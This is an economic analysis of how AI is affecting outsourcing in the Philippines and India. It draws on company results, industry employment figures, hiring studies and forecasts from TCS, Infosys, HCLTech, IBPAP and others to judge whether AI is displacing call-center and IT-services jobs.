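TaskUs, which began in the Philippines, has kept growing. StockStory's *TaskUs (NASDAQ:TASK) Surprises With Q2 CY2026 Sales and Non-GAAP EPS Beat* (2026) gives $301 million as the midpoint of the company's third-quarter revenue forecast, and TaskUs (2026) then reported $314.7 million. In 2025 its fastest-growing line was services for AI developers, such as labeling data and testing models. TP reports double-digit growth in the same business. Outsourcers have so far found new work in AI, though the results don't show how many former phone agents do this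 work or what they are paid.

Genpact, which started as General Electric's back office in India, does finance, accounting and claims work. In the third quarter of 2025, revenue from the business line that includes its data and AI services rose 20 percent to $311 million. That line also covers consulting and other technology work, so AI sales were at most 24 percent of total revenue. Revenue from traditional services grew about 3 percent to $980 million.

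None of this looks like the collapse that some people in the AI industry predicted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2025 that customer support jobs would be "totally gone", but in May 2026 he said he was "delighted to be wrong" about the speed of job losses (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). Sellers also cites a forecast by the research firm Cavell that the number of human contact-center agents worldwide will rise from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029. Cavell estimates that automation will prevent another 1.9 million jobs from being added, which is more than half of the growth that would otherwise have occurred.

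### Why companies hold back

Companies give several reasons for automating less than the software allows, and the models have weakened some of them more than others.

Errors are the problem that comes up most often. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. Newer models invent policies less often, especially when the software makes them answer from the company's own documents. But at a million conversations a month, an error rate of 1 percent still means 10,000 wrong answers, and one mistaken instruction can cause the same error thousands of times before anyone notices.

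Even with better models, a company is still liable for a mistake whether a person or a program made it, and a bank or insurer may also have to explain a decision to its regulator. Banks and insurers can let software answer questions about opening hours long before they let it refuse a claim. This may protect offshore work for banks, insurers and hospitals, which are among the Philippine industry's main customers, for longer than it protects work for retailers.

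Until recently, old systems were a strong reason for delay. A call-center agent may look up accounts in a program from the 1990s that other software can't connect to, so a bot could explain the refund policy but not issue the refund. AI agents can now operate such a program by clicking and typing, much as the agents in the Remote Labor Index work on an ordinary desktop. AI also makes it cheaper to write the missing connections. The remaining obstacle is permission, because people will try to talk a bot that can move money into doing so. Old systems did much to protect routine account work from automation, but of the reasons for delay on this list, they have probably weakened the most.

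Some customers want to deal with a person. In a Gartner survey from late 2023, 64 percent said they would prefer that companies not use AI in customer service, and Alibaba's customers gave its 2024 system lower ratings even when it solved their problems. The survey respondents may have been judging the clumsy bots they knew. Applicants in the Philippine hiring experiment mostly chose the AI interviewer, perhaps because it was available immediately, and callers facing a 20-minute hold might also choose AI. Upset or frightened callers will probably keep asking for a person.

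Of the reasons to keep human agents, cost is the one that could grow stronger. Patrick Quinlan, a Gartner analyst whom Sellers quotes, expects full automation to be "prohibitively expensive for most organizations". Whether he is right depends on the price of software, which Gartner may have forecast wrongly, and on the last few percent of queries, which are the rarest and hardest to automate. A company can avoid that expense by automating the common queries and leaving the rest to agents in Manila. It would then need a smaller team of more experienced agents and have little use for beginners, who used to learn on the easy calls.

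## Financial accounts of India's IT-services exporters

India's software outsourcers have relied on beginners even more than call centers have. Six of them publish accounts every quarter: Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro, Tech Mahindra and Cognizant, an American company with most of its staff in India. Unlike any trial, these accounts cover whole firms over several years, but they don't separate the effect of AI from everything else that affected the firms.

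### The pyramid

For nearly three decades, work that cost $150 an hour in New York went to engineers in Bengaluru who cost a fraction of that. Outsourcing firms kept part of the difference and grew by hiring more engineers, as Kashish explains in a newsletter from the Indian stockbroker Zerodha. Most of the engineers were recent graduates working under a few senior staff, an arrangement the industry calls the pyramid.

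Suppose a bank hires a team of 80 juniors at $25 an hour and 20 seniors at $50. The juniors cost the outsourcer $15 an hour and the seniors $40, and everyone works 2,000 hours a year. AI then lets three juniors do the work of five. (The numbers are invented.)

| Per year | Before AI | With AI, billed by the hour | With AI, fixed price cut by 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors on the team | 80 | 48 | 48 |
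| Bank pays | $6.0 million | $4.4 million | $4.5 million |
| Outsourcer pays its team | $4.0 million | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Outsourcer keeps, before overheads | $2.0 million | $1.4 million | $1.5 million |
| Share of revenue it keeps | 33% | 31% | 32% |

The outsourcer's profit falls by about 30 percent, but its profit margin barely changes. A steady margin is therefore weak evidence that AI hasn't harmed a firm.

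A bank that outsources its IT work still needs its systems to run, so AI threatens to lower the price of this work before it reduces the volume. The bank stops buying only if its own staff can do the work with the same tools. In the Reuters report *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts as clients demand more* (Ishwarbharath, Abhirami and Suresh, 2026), executives said they were already losing some work entirely in this way.

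### Revenue and headcount

The six firms' combined revenue rose about 2.4 percent a year, from $95.9 billion in FY23 to $103.1 billion in FY26, counting Cognizant by calendar year. That was probably slower than American inflation. Headcount stayed near 1.9 million, so nearly all of the growth came from higher revenue per worker.

| Company | FY26 revenue | Growth on a year earlier, July–September 2026 | Operating margin, same quarter | Staff, March 2026 | Change in staff, FY26 |
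|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | $30.0 billion | 2.8% | 24.0% | 584,519 | −23,460 |
| Infosys | $20.2 billion | 1.5% | 21.0% | 328,594 | +5,016 |
| HCLTech | $14.7 billion | 2.6% | 18.2% | 227,181 | +3,761 |
| Wipro | about $10.4 billion | 0.6% | 16.5% | 242,156 | +8,810 |
| Tech Mahindra | $6.4 billion | 7.2% | 14.8% | 147,623 | −1,108 |

The growth rates and margins come from Dhruvaraj (2026), *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*. The growth rates are in constant currency, which removes the effect of exchange rates.

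TCS's revenue fell 2.4 percent in constant currency in FY26, but the decline came from its business in India, so it is not evidence that AI reduced the company's exports. Revenue from clients in India fell 28.6 percent as a large project for the state telecom company BSNL wound down (TCS 2026). India had supplied 8.6 percent of TCS's revenue, so this drop alone took about 2.5 percentage points off the total, which means foreign revenue was flat.

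Some press reports put the five Indian firms' combined job losses in FY26 at 6,981, and others at 7,389. The companies' figures add up to a net loss of 6,981, after a gain of 12,718 in FY25. TCS went from 607,979 staff to 584,519, according to Zee Business' *TCS Q4FY26 Results* (2026), and Wipro gained about 8,810, according to Business Today's *Wipro adds 135 employees in Q4* (2026). Infosys grew by 1.55 percent, or about 5,016 people, according to Baroda eTrade (2026). HCLTech (2026) and Tech Mahindra published their own headcount changes.

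TCS lost more people than the five firms did combined, since the other four together added about 16,500. Reuters puts TCS's layoffs last year at more than 12,000, while Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) puts them at nearly 20,000. The higher figure probably includes people who left on their own and whom TCS didn't replace.

The five firms then added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025. Because they had lost about 10,000 in the six months to March, they grew by only about 6,000 people, or 0.4 percent, over the full year to September. TCS accounted for about 13,500 of the 16,055 but still had some 10,000 fewer staff than in March 2025.

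### Graduate hiring before and after 2023

In FY22, as companies moved more of their business online after the pandemic, TCS hired about 100,000 graduates and Infosys about 85,000. For FY27, TCS expects to hire 25,000 and Infosys 20,000, according to Business Standard, a combined drop of about three-quarters. HCLTech hired 11,744 in FY26, less than half its FY23 intake.

FY22 was an unusual year, however. Tofler's *India IT Industry Outlook* (2026), a study of 30 firms, found that operating margins narrowed from 28.4 to 23.9 percent and attributes this to wage inflation during the hiring surge of FY22 and FY23. When demand weakened, the firms had more junior staff than they could bill for. Infosys hired about 11,900 graduates in FY24, down from more than 50,000 the year before. AI tools at that time could suggest lines of code but could rarely finish a task alone, so AI can't explain most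 of the initial fall in graduate hiring. It better explains why hiring has recovered so little since.

V. Balakrishnan, a former chief financial officer of Infosys, told Reuters that "the pyramid model is gone" because coding agents can do the basic coding. The latest hiring figures don't quite fit this claim. Graduates made up 60 to 65 percent of net new staff in the first half of FY27, according to data from the research firm UnearthInsight cited by Business Standard.

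Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told the newspaper that replacement hiring was falling short of layoffs, particularly among people with five to 12 years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and infrastructure support. AI may therefore be removing mid-career jobs as well as reducing entry-level ones. Graduates cost less and can learn the new tools in training, while a tester with eight years' experience costs more and has a skill that clients no longer want to pay for. In 2025 HCLTech's chief executive, C. Vijayakumar, said that some staff freed up by productivity gains were hard to place elsewhere in the company.

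### What clients ask for

Sandeep Kalra, the chief executive of Persistent Systems, a mid-sized outsourcer, told Reuters that clients wanted the same work for 25 to 30 percent less. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle*, reports that some clients are asking mid-contract for lower prices, more work at the same price or a share of the gains from AI. Only lower prices directly cut the outsourcer's revenue. A Gartner analyst told Dhruvaraj that such renegotiations were not yet widespread and came mostly from large clients that could measure what AI had saved.

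HCLTech has given the most figures on the price cuts. In *HCL Technologies Limited Q4 & Annual FY'26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Vijayakumar estimated that a deal once worth $100 million might now be worth $80 million. HCLTech's new bookings were flat at $9.3 billion in FY26, and he said reaching the same total took at least 25 to 30 percent more effort. The company also turned down deals that would have added at least $1 billion because they made no commercial sense.

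Vijayakumar expects AI to take 2 to 3 percent a year off HCLTech's revenue. An analyst on the call objected that clients had always won price cuts of 10 to 15 percent over the life of a renewed contract, which came to about the same yearly rate. Vijayakumar replied that the AI effect came on top of those cuts and that very little of it had yet appeared in reported results.

He is optimistic about the wider market. He puts 40 percent of the industry in services that AI could shrink by 3 to 5 percent a year, 55 percent in services such as data and cybersecurity that could grow about 10 percent, and 5 percent in new AI work growing 30 percent. At these rates, the market would grow by more than 5 percent in the first year. But HCLTech forecast its own growth at only 1 to 4 percent in FY27. Either the growing services will expand more slowly than he expects, or other suppliers are winning much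 of that business.

Prices at Infosys appear to have risen. Its chief financial officer, Jayesh Sanghrajka, told analysts that most of FY26's growth came from pricing, because volumes were weak. Later in the call he said that clients would get most of the productivity gains. Kashish reconciles the two remarks by distinguishing new AI work, which sells at high prices, from old work, where clients know what AI saves and demand those savings.

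The way these firms measure volume may also explain part of it. They usually count billed hours, and pricing is the revenue per hour. If a job takes 40 percent fewer hours and the client pays 25 percent less for it, the accounts show volume down 40 percent and pricing up 25 percent.

### Paying for results

TCS's chief executive, K. Krithivasan, told Reuters that about 80 percent of the contracts in its finance, human resources and other business services segment now depend on outcomes. A person with knowledge of the matter said the share had doubled since late 2023. The segment does back-office work, so the figure is weak evidence about contracts in TCS's larger software business.

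Other deals divide the gain and the risk differently. Cognizant and Germany's Daimler Truck agreed in February to split the savings from AI. Under a 2025 deal with the German utility E.ON, HCLTech receives nothing in the first year, and its later payments depend on efficiency gains and business results. Tech Mahindra wants to sell invoice processing in units it calls "service tokens". Each token stands for a piece of the process, whether a person or software does it, so the client would see the price change as software takes over.

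Mohit Joshi, Tech Mahindra's chief executive, told analysts that some rivals were setting prices that assumed productivity gains of 70 to 80 percent over five to seven years, and guaranteeing those prices even as chips became more expensive. Such contracts could lose money if the software doesn't deliver those gains, and for now they push down the prices that more cautious firms can charge.

### How much revenue comes from AI

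TCS and Infosys each attribute about a tenth of their revenue to AI. TCS's AI revenue reached an annual rate of $3.1 billion in the September quarter, up from $2.3 billion in the March quarter. Infosys's AI revenue grew 29 percent in three months, to 10.5 percent of its total revenue, according to webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026). HCLTech's "advanced AI" revenue was $219 million in the quarter, about 6 percent of its total. Each company uses its own definition of AI work, so the shares aren't comparable, and some of the growth may be existing work relabeled as AI.

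Even if all the AI revenue is new, it has barely covered the decline in other revenue. Infosys (2026) reported total revenue of $5.08 billion in the June quarter, 8.2 percent of it from AI. Together with the September figures, this implies that AI revenue rose by about $120 million in three months while all other revenue fell by about $80 million, or nearly 2 percent.

Cognizant used AI to rebuild the transport management software of Odyssey, a logistics company, at a net saving of 37 percent over the usual approach. If clients received the whole saving, Cognizant would have to sell 59 percent more such projects to earn the same revenue. The brokerage Systematix, cited by webindia123, expects new demand to outgrow the price cuts in the long run but says pressure on prices could get worse first.

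TCS is trying to create demand for its services by sending engineers to work inside clients' businesses and get AI systems running there. *TCS bets on 8,900 AI deployment engineers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company wants to move 1 to 1.5 percent of its staff into this role, or 5,900 to 8,900 people at its June headcount. Moving existing employees adds no jobs by itself, and even the upper figure is well under half of the jobs TCS shed in FY26. The engineers could bring in other work, but each successful project may also reduce the support the client buys afterward.

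### Why margins held

TCS's operating margin reached 25 percent in FY26, its highest in four years, and in the September quarter the margins of all five Indian firms held steady or rose. Cost cutting and AI explain some of this. Margins also depend on the mix of junior and senior staff, so price cuts need not lower them.

The falling rupee also helped, because these firms earn mostly dollars, pounds and euros but pay most of their staff in rupees. According to PTI's *Indian IT faces AI reset* (2026), Infosys's revenue grew 9.6 percent in rupees in FY26 but only 3.1 percent in constant currency. At HCLTech the figures were 11.2 and 3.9 percent. HCLTech's finance chief said exchange rates added 0.65 percentage points to its margin in the March quarter. A weaker rupee raises the outsourcers' reported profits without bringing India any more foreign currency.

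### Weak demand, in-house centers and visas

The firms' growth had slowed before AI could have done much damage. *Navigating a low growth cycle amid GenAI driven uncertainties* (2026), by the Indian credit rating agency ICRA, describes AI as a new disruption to companies that had already faced several quarters of weak demand in the United States and Europe. HCLTech's recent losses also had ordinary causes: two American telecom clients cut their optional spending, other clients canceled two software projects, and a manufacturer and a retailer scaled back for their own business reasons.

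Weak demand can't be the whole explanation, though, because some smaller rivals are growing fast. In April to June 2026, revenue rose 16 percent at Persistent and by a third at Coforge, both mid-sized firms, compared with 1 to 3 percent at TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech. Some of Coforge's growth came from buying other companies. Analysts told Reuters that smaller firms send senior people quickly and price flexibly. AI has also made the largest firms' huge workforces less of an advantage in winning contracts.

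Clients are also doing more of the work themselves through in-house offshore centers in India. These centers earned $98.4 billion and employed 2.36 million people in FY26, according to *India's offshore tech hubs hit $98.4 billion revenue in FY26* (Ishwarbharath and Suresh, 2026). In 2024 the industry expected them to earn $99 billion to $105 billion by 2030. The centers had 1.9 million staff in FY24, so they added more than 400,000 people in two years while the big outsourcers barely grew. Their revenue is mostly what parent companies pay to cover the centers' costs plus a markup, so it rises with salaries and rent even when the centers do no more work.

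AI may be one reason for the growth of these centers, which compete with the outsourcers. Ishwarbharath and Suresh list inflation, American visa costs and disruption from AI among the reasons that multinationals are taking technology work back from suppliers. The study of firms that adopted GitHub's coding assistant found no shift of hiring toward India, so AI may be changing who employs Indian engineers more than it changes multinationals' demand for them.

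In September 2025 the United States imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which Indian firms use to send engineers to American clients. TCS has since spent more on subcontractors, partly to meet demand for skills at short notice. Infosys and HCLTech expect their subcontracting costs to stay stable. The fee mainly raises the firms' costs, but if they respond by moving jobs from the United States to India, their revenue also falls, as TP's did when it moved work offshore.

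### The fall in share prices

By August 2026 the Nifty IT index, which tracks ten Indian IT companies, had lost a fifth of its value, or $73 billion, since January. Four of the five largest firms had increased their profits in FY26, so investors were mostly reacting to what they expected in later years. The index doesn't show how much of the fall came from fear of AI and how much from worries about demand. Infosys forecast FY27 revenue growth of 1.5–3.5 percent in April, then lowered the forecast to 1.5–3 percent in July and 1–2 percent in October.

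## Industry and national employment statistics

Company accounts cover only the firms that publish them. Industry totals also count private companies, in-house centers and rivals that pick up work a listed firm loses, so they give a better estimate of how many people still have these jobs. They are much less useful for explaining why that number changes.

### The totals so far

Call-center and business-process companies in the Philippines employed 1.68 million people in 2025, up from 1.62 million in 2024, according to Daily Tribune's *AI remains helpful to contact centers*. Employment in the whole IT-BPM industry also grew by close to 4 percent, from 1.82 million to 1.89 million. Revenue in the call-center segment rose faster, from $31.7 billion to $33.9 billion, so revenue per worker rose about 3 percent. Pay in the segment rose 3 to 5 percent, which is enough to explain the increase in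 revenue per worker without any effect from AI.

Haidee Enriquez, president of the segment's trade group, argues that this growth counters the common belief that AI displaces workers. But the growth is slowing. IBPAP counted about 1.7 million workers in 2023, so the industry added roughly 120,000 jobs in 2024 and 70,000 in 2025. *AI, global competition force Philippines' IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (Cruz, 2026) reports IBPAP forecasts of 1.96 million workers for 2026 and 1.99 million for 2027, which would mean about 30,000 new jobs in 2027.

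IBPAP expects revenue to grow 7 percent that year, to $45.3 billion, and jobs to grow 1.5 percent, so revenue per worker would have to rise more than 5 percent. That could happen if firms kept part of the gain from AI, or if they moved into work that pays better.

India's total rose too, by about 135,000 jobs, or 2.3 percent, in FY26. IANS's *Contract staffing in India's tech sector grows four times faster* (2026) reports that IT contract staff grew 10.1 percent, against 2.3 percent for permanent employees. Firms can let contract staff go when a project ends, so these job gains are less secure than the total suggests. Overall demand for technology workers rose 10 percent in a year, while demand for entry-level IT staff eased, according to IANS's *Indian IT sector's recruitment grows 10 pc annually* (2026).

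South Africa added 26,346 jobs serving foreign clients in its 2025/26 financial year, its best result since 2018 (Mzekandaba, 2026, *GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave*). That is more than a third as many as the Philippines added in 2025, from a far smaller base. Clients are therefore still sending office work abroad, and some of the slowdown in the Philippines may be due to competition from other countries.

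### The cut to the 2028 targets

In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, IBPAP announced a six-year plan to double the industry's revenue from $29.5 billion in 2021 to $59 billion in 2028. *IT-BPM revenue to double by 2028* (2022) reports that the plan also called for 1.1 million more jobs, 54 percent of them in the countryside, which would bring total employment to 2.5 million. In June 2026 the call-center group was still optimistic about meeting its share of the plan, although its segment would have had to grow 11 percent a year to do so. In July IBPAP replaced the target with a range.

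| | 2022 plan | Best case, July 2026 | Downside case, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in 2028 | 2.5 million | 2.14 million | 1.85 million |
| Revenue in 2028 | $59 billion | $50.5 billion | $43.3 billion |
| Job growth needed per year from 2025 | 9.6% | 4.0% | −0.9% |
| Revenue growth needed per year from 2025 | 13.5% | 7.8% | 2.4% |
| Revenue per worker in 2028 | $23,600 | $23,600 | $23,400 |

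J.C. Punongbayan, an economist at the University of the Philippines, calculated the first two job growth rates in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The best case requires about as much growth as the industry achieved in 2025, so he reads the downgrade partly as a correction of an overambitious plan. The revenue figures support his reading. Revenue grew about 8.1 percent a year between 2021 and 2025, and three more years at that rate would bring it to $50.9 billion, almost exactly the new best case. IBPAP could therefore have reached that figure by extending the past trend, without considering AI.

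Revenue per worker is nearly the same in all three columns. The best case cuts both jobs and revenue by 14 percent from the 2022 plan, so IBPAP now expects to sell less work at about the same revenue per worker as it assumed before ChatGPT. If it expected AI to let each agent handle many more queries and firms to keep much of the gain, revenue per worker would be higher than in the 2022 plan. The similar figures could mean that IBPAP expects clients to get the whole gain from AI, or that it expects AI to have little effect and clients to buy less than it had hoped.

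In IBPAP's downside case, the industry would have about 40,000 fewer workers than in 2025 but higher revenue. According to Cruz, IBPAP based this case on policies that might discourage investors, the supply of talent, infrastructure and the difficulty of doing business. These are old complaints about the Philippines, and rapid improvement in AI could produce a worse result.

The 2028 range is also somewhat hard to reconcile with IBPAP's own forecast of 1.99 million workers in 2027. Reaching the best case would take 7.5 percent growth in one year, about twice the 2025 rate, and the downside case would mean losing 140,000 jobs. The middle of the range is almost exactly the 2027 figure, which suggests that hiring in 2028 will do little more than replace the people who leave.

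IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, gave several reasons for the cut. Zapanta, in *Philippine BPOs slash growth goals on AI shift*, quotes him as saying that AI is "a real development" but that "we have not really seen it scale yet". He said AI trials had affected some entry-level jobs and employers had moved those workers to other roles. He also blamed competition from countries such as South Africa, Egypt and Colombia, and geopolitical uncertainty, which has made clients slower to decide where to expand. Punongbayan adds that American bills against offshoring may lead clients to postpone expansion before any of them becomes law. Madrid's account of AI's effect is based on what member companies told the association, and they have an interest in reassuring their clients and staff.

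### How jobs can disappear while the total rises

A change in an industry's total employment is the net of jobs gained and lost. The Philippine total rose by 70,000 in 2025. Hypothetically, that could have happened if AI had removed 91,000 jobs, or 5 percent of the work firms did in 2024, while new contracts added 161,000. It could also have happened if AI had removed none and clients had ordered much less new work. Measuring displacement requires knowing how many people the industry would have employed without AI, which headcounts do not show.

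Workers who lose out may also never appear in the statistics. When software takes over an agent's queries and the company moves her to another job, she still counts in the employment total, but the company no longer needs to hire someone for that job. The graduate it would have hired takes a job in a shop or goes without work. Lower turnover would also reduce openings for graduates. If 40 percent of workers left each year, the Philippine industry would have needed about 800,000 hires in 2025 to grow by 70,000. If AI made the job easier and only 30 percent left, it would have needed about 620,000 for the same growth, nearly a quarter fewer.

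Hiring also changes well before headcount does. In a study of GitHub's coding assistant, Raymond and Dillon found that technical hiring was 7.6 percent lower a year after firms reached the contract review that made buying the tool easier. The average firm in their sample had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so the drop meant 16 fewer hires over the year, or about 2 percent of technical staff. They could not distinguish a headcount change of that size from zero. Annual statistics for a whole industry would be even less likely to show it.

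### Studies that try to isolate AI

To separate the effect of AI from other influences, most studies compare occupations or firms in the same economy that differ in their exposure to AI. As in the chat-assistant study, the comparison is valid only if the groups would have moved in parallel without AI, which is hard to establish for a period that included a pandemic, a hiring boom and a steep rise in interest rates.

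The main Philippine study comes from Ma. Christina Epetia, a researcher at the central bank's research academy, and Ralph Joshua Macarasig. Epetia presented it at the University of the Philippines in March 2026, according to the seminar notice, UP Diliman's *Labor Market Effects of Artificial Intelligence*. They matched Philippine occupations to American ones by the similarity of their tasks, checked the matches by hand, and gave each occupation an exposure score. They then estimated a "long difference", which relates the change in an outcome over several years to that score:

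change from 2019 to 2024 = a + b × exposure + everything else

Epetia and Macarasig found that real wages grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI, but found no clear relationship between exposure and employment growth or the risk of unemployment. Among occupations with low complementarity with AI, however, the more exposed ones had slower job growth and a greater rise in the risk of unemployment. The results also varied with how closely an occupation is tied to the IT-BPM industry.

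This is the best evidence so far that AI may already be eliminating jobs in the Philippines, though it is not strong. The pandemic fell between the two years compared and affected occupations differently, since office workers could keep their jobs by working from home while shops and restaurants closed. If that protected the exposed occupations, the study understates any harm from AI. But many employers also learned during the pandemic to do without some clerks, and those losses would be counted as an effect of AI. Most Filipinos in exposed, low-complementarity occupations work for domestic employers, so the result may have little bearing on call centers. The 2024 data are also too early to show the effects of software that handles whole conversations.

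A University of the Philippines thesis, *Automation risk and job polarization in the Philippines*, scored 443 occupations by how easily machines could take them over and found that this had limited and inconsistent effects on employment growth between 2018 and 2023. Its data end a year after ChatGPT's release, so a similar result would be likely even if AI later had a large effect.

For South Asia, the best evidence comes from job advertisements. World Bank economists used a difference-in-differences design to compare listings for occupations more and less exposed to AI before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The listings came from the labor market research firm Lightcast, whose database holds 28 million for 2020 to 2025. Listings for the most exposed and most replaceable jobs fell about 20 percent relative to others (World Bank 2025). The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting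 job markets in South Asia?* reports that listings for call-center agents fell 24 percent relative to those for machine operators. Listings for jobs that are exposed but hard to automate, such as teaching and law, showed no such drop.

Call-center listings fell by 24 percent relative to listings for machine operators, which may have grown, so the absolute fall may have been smaller. The World Bank's economists describe the drop as immediate, but few companies could have rebuilt a call center around a chatbot within weeks of its release. At about the same time, Indian IT firms began to slow hiring after their post-pandemic boom, which would have affected programmers and support staff much more than factory workers. The chatbot and the hiring slowdown probably both contributed to the drop.

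India's computer services exports rose 30 percent between ChatGPT's release and the autumn of 2025, according to Dhanam's *India's software exports surge 30% after ChatGPT launch, but FDI lags behind*. *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (Ohnsorge 2026), by the World Bank's chief economist for South Asia, notes both this surge and the hiring slowdown in outsourcing. AI could explain this if it let firms deliver more with fewer recruits. Exports could also grow while hiring slowed if firms put surplus staff to work, though only for a while, or if salaries rose at in-house centers.

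*The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026) compares 13 listed Indian IT firms between FY10 and FY25, scoring each by how exposed its business lines are to AI. After 2022, annual net hiring fell from 8.3 to 3.1 percent at the more exposed firms but stayed near 7.7 percent at firms that mainly do engineering research. The estimated effect on hiring nearly disappears after controlling for lasting differences between firms and conditions common to each year. It is negative and statistically significant only in the part of the data with the most reliable headcounts. With 13 firms, one or two could drive the result, and hiring at the more exposed firms may have slowed because they hired more heavily in the boom.

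### Young workers in the United States

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the largest study of its kind, covers American workers. It uses records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month through June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compares employment by age within each group.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 6 percent overall. The gap among young workers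 came from less hiring, since those in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

The three economists call these facts descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. In their regression comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the gap for young workers is 18 percentage points. It falls to 9 points and becomes statistically weak when they allow for the share of college graduates in each occupation. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data. But the gap has kept widening since interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms.

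For the exporting countries, the study is most useful for showing how total employment can remain steady while employment falls among beginners. It doesn't show whether the missing American jobs were replaced by software or moved to countries such as the Philippines. The economists report that the pattern remains when they take outsourcing into account, but payroll records from American employers don't cover work that moves overseas.

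Raymond and Dillon provide more direct evidence, because they observed both the purchase of an AI tool and hiring in India. Their design also doesn't depend on comparing occupations. Among firms that adopted the tool because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent, while hiring of experienced engineers showed no clear change.

The headline estimate, a 29 percent fall in technical hiring, is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval running from a fall of about 61 percent to a rise of about 9 percent. The smaller estimate for all firms that reached a review, 7.6 percent, is more certain. The tool explains an estimated tenth to half of the fall in technical hiring at these firms between 2022 and 2024, depending on how far the estimates apply to other adopters. Interest rates, earlier overhiring, a change in American tax rules or other uses of AI could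 account for the rest. Attributing the whole post-2022 slump in software hiring to AI probably overstates AI's effect by a factor of two or more.

Among the 4,509 firms that already had staff in India, technical hiring there fell about 6 percent after a review, compared with 3 percent in the home country. The estimate for India is much less precise, and the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 35 percent to a rise of about 36 percent. The results show no evidence of a shift offshore, but they don't rule out a large shift in either direction.

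### Is AI increasing offshore hiring?

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI is creating offshore jobs. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers* quotes him as calling this the "Jevons paradox in action". The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased coal use, because people found more uses for cheaper power. In Slok's version, AI makes each customer conversation cheaper, so companies pay for many more. His evidence is that Philippine call-center employment rose every year from 2016 to 2025, nearly doubling to 2 million, and that unemployment fell in both the Philippines and India between 2021 and July 2026.

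The job figures don't support the claim that AI is driving employment growth. The IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP) counts a 64 percent rise in jobs across the whole industry, not just call centers, and much of that rise came before companies could buy software that holds a conversation. If AI were driving the growth, hiring should have sped up as the software improved. Instead, job growth slowed from about 7 percent in 2024 to about 4 percent in 2025, and IBPAP expects it to slow further.

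The unemployment rates are even weaker evidence. The Philippine rate fell to about 5 percent from 9 percent in the second year of the pandemic, when much of the economy had been closed. Slok writes that outsourcing "accounts for a large share of employment" in the two countries, but it employs under 4 percent of workers in the Philippines and about 1 percent in India. If the Philippine industry had lost 100,000 jobs and none of those people had found other work, the unemployment rate would have been about 0.2 percentage points higher, too little to notice in a four-point fall.

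Jevons's argument also holds only if demand is elastic enough to meet the condition in the headcount formula, and Slok cites neither prices nor volumes. By the same logic, cheaper conversations should raise demand for agents in the United States as well as in Manila. But payroll data presented by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, show little sign of a boom. Since 2022, employment of older American customer service representatives has held steady or grown, while employment of the youngest has fallen.

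A simpler explanation for the growth in Manila is that clients under pressure to cut costs are moving work there from more expensive countries, as TP reports its own clients doing. Accent software and writing assistants may be speeding up these moves. That would increase offshore hiring at the expense of workers in richer countries rather than through new demand, and the increase would end once clients had moved all the work they wanted to. The call-center group's own survey offers some support, since executives ranked the adoption of AI and other new technology third among the causes of growth in 2025, behind larger contracts from existing clients and the addition of new ones.

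Other evidence for the optimistic view has similar gaps. The payments company Ramp and the workforce data firm Revelio Labs studied 21,559 American firms and found that those spending most on AI increased their staff by 10.2 percent in the two years after adoption, according to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*. But Raymond and Dillon found that early buyers of the coding assistant were already hiring faster before it existed. Firms that are doing well both buy new tools and hire people, so the comparison can't show that AI spending caused the hiring.

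Economists at the Japanese bank Nomura conclude that AI has so far created more jobs than it has destroyed in India, and see a similar pattern in the Philippines, according to The Next Web's *In India, AI is creating more jobs than it destroys, Nomura finds*. They add that the losses fall mostly on support staff, few of whom move into the new jobs, which go mostly to IT graduates. If the net figure is right, it would still be better news for India, which has many engineers, than for the Philippines. Nasscom, India's IT industry association, has reason to be optimistic, but it now warns that AI could shrink the traditional markets for software maintenance and call centers, according to Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026).

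### Data that would show displacement

Job advertisements are the easiest data to start with because job sites already hold them. A useful series would separate beginner jobs from team-leader jobs, and simple customer service from claims or fraud work. It would still miss jobs that companies fill through referrals and include some that they don't intend to fill. If advertisements for staff to handle password resets and refund queries fell while demand for claims staff held steady, that would point to AI much more clearly than a fall in both, which a weak American economy could cause.

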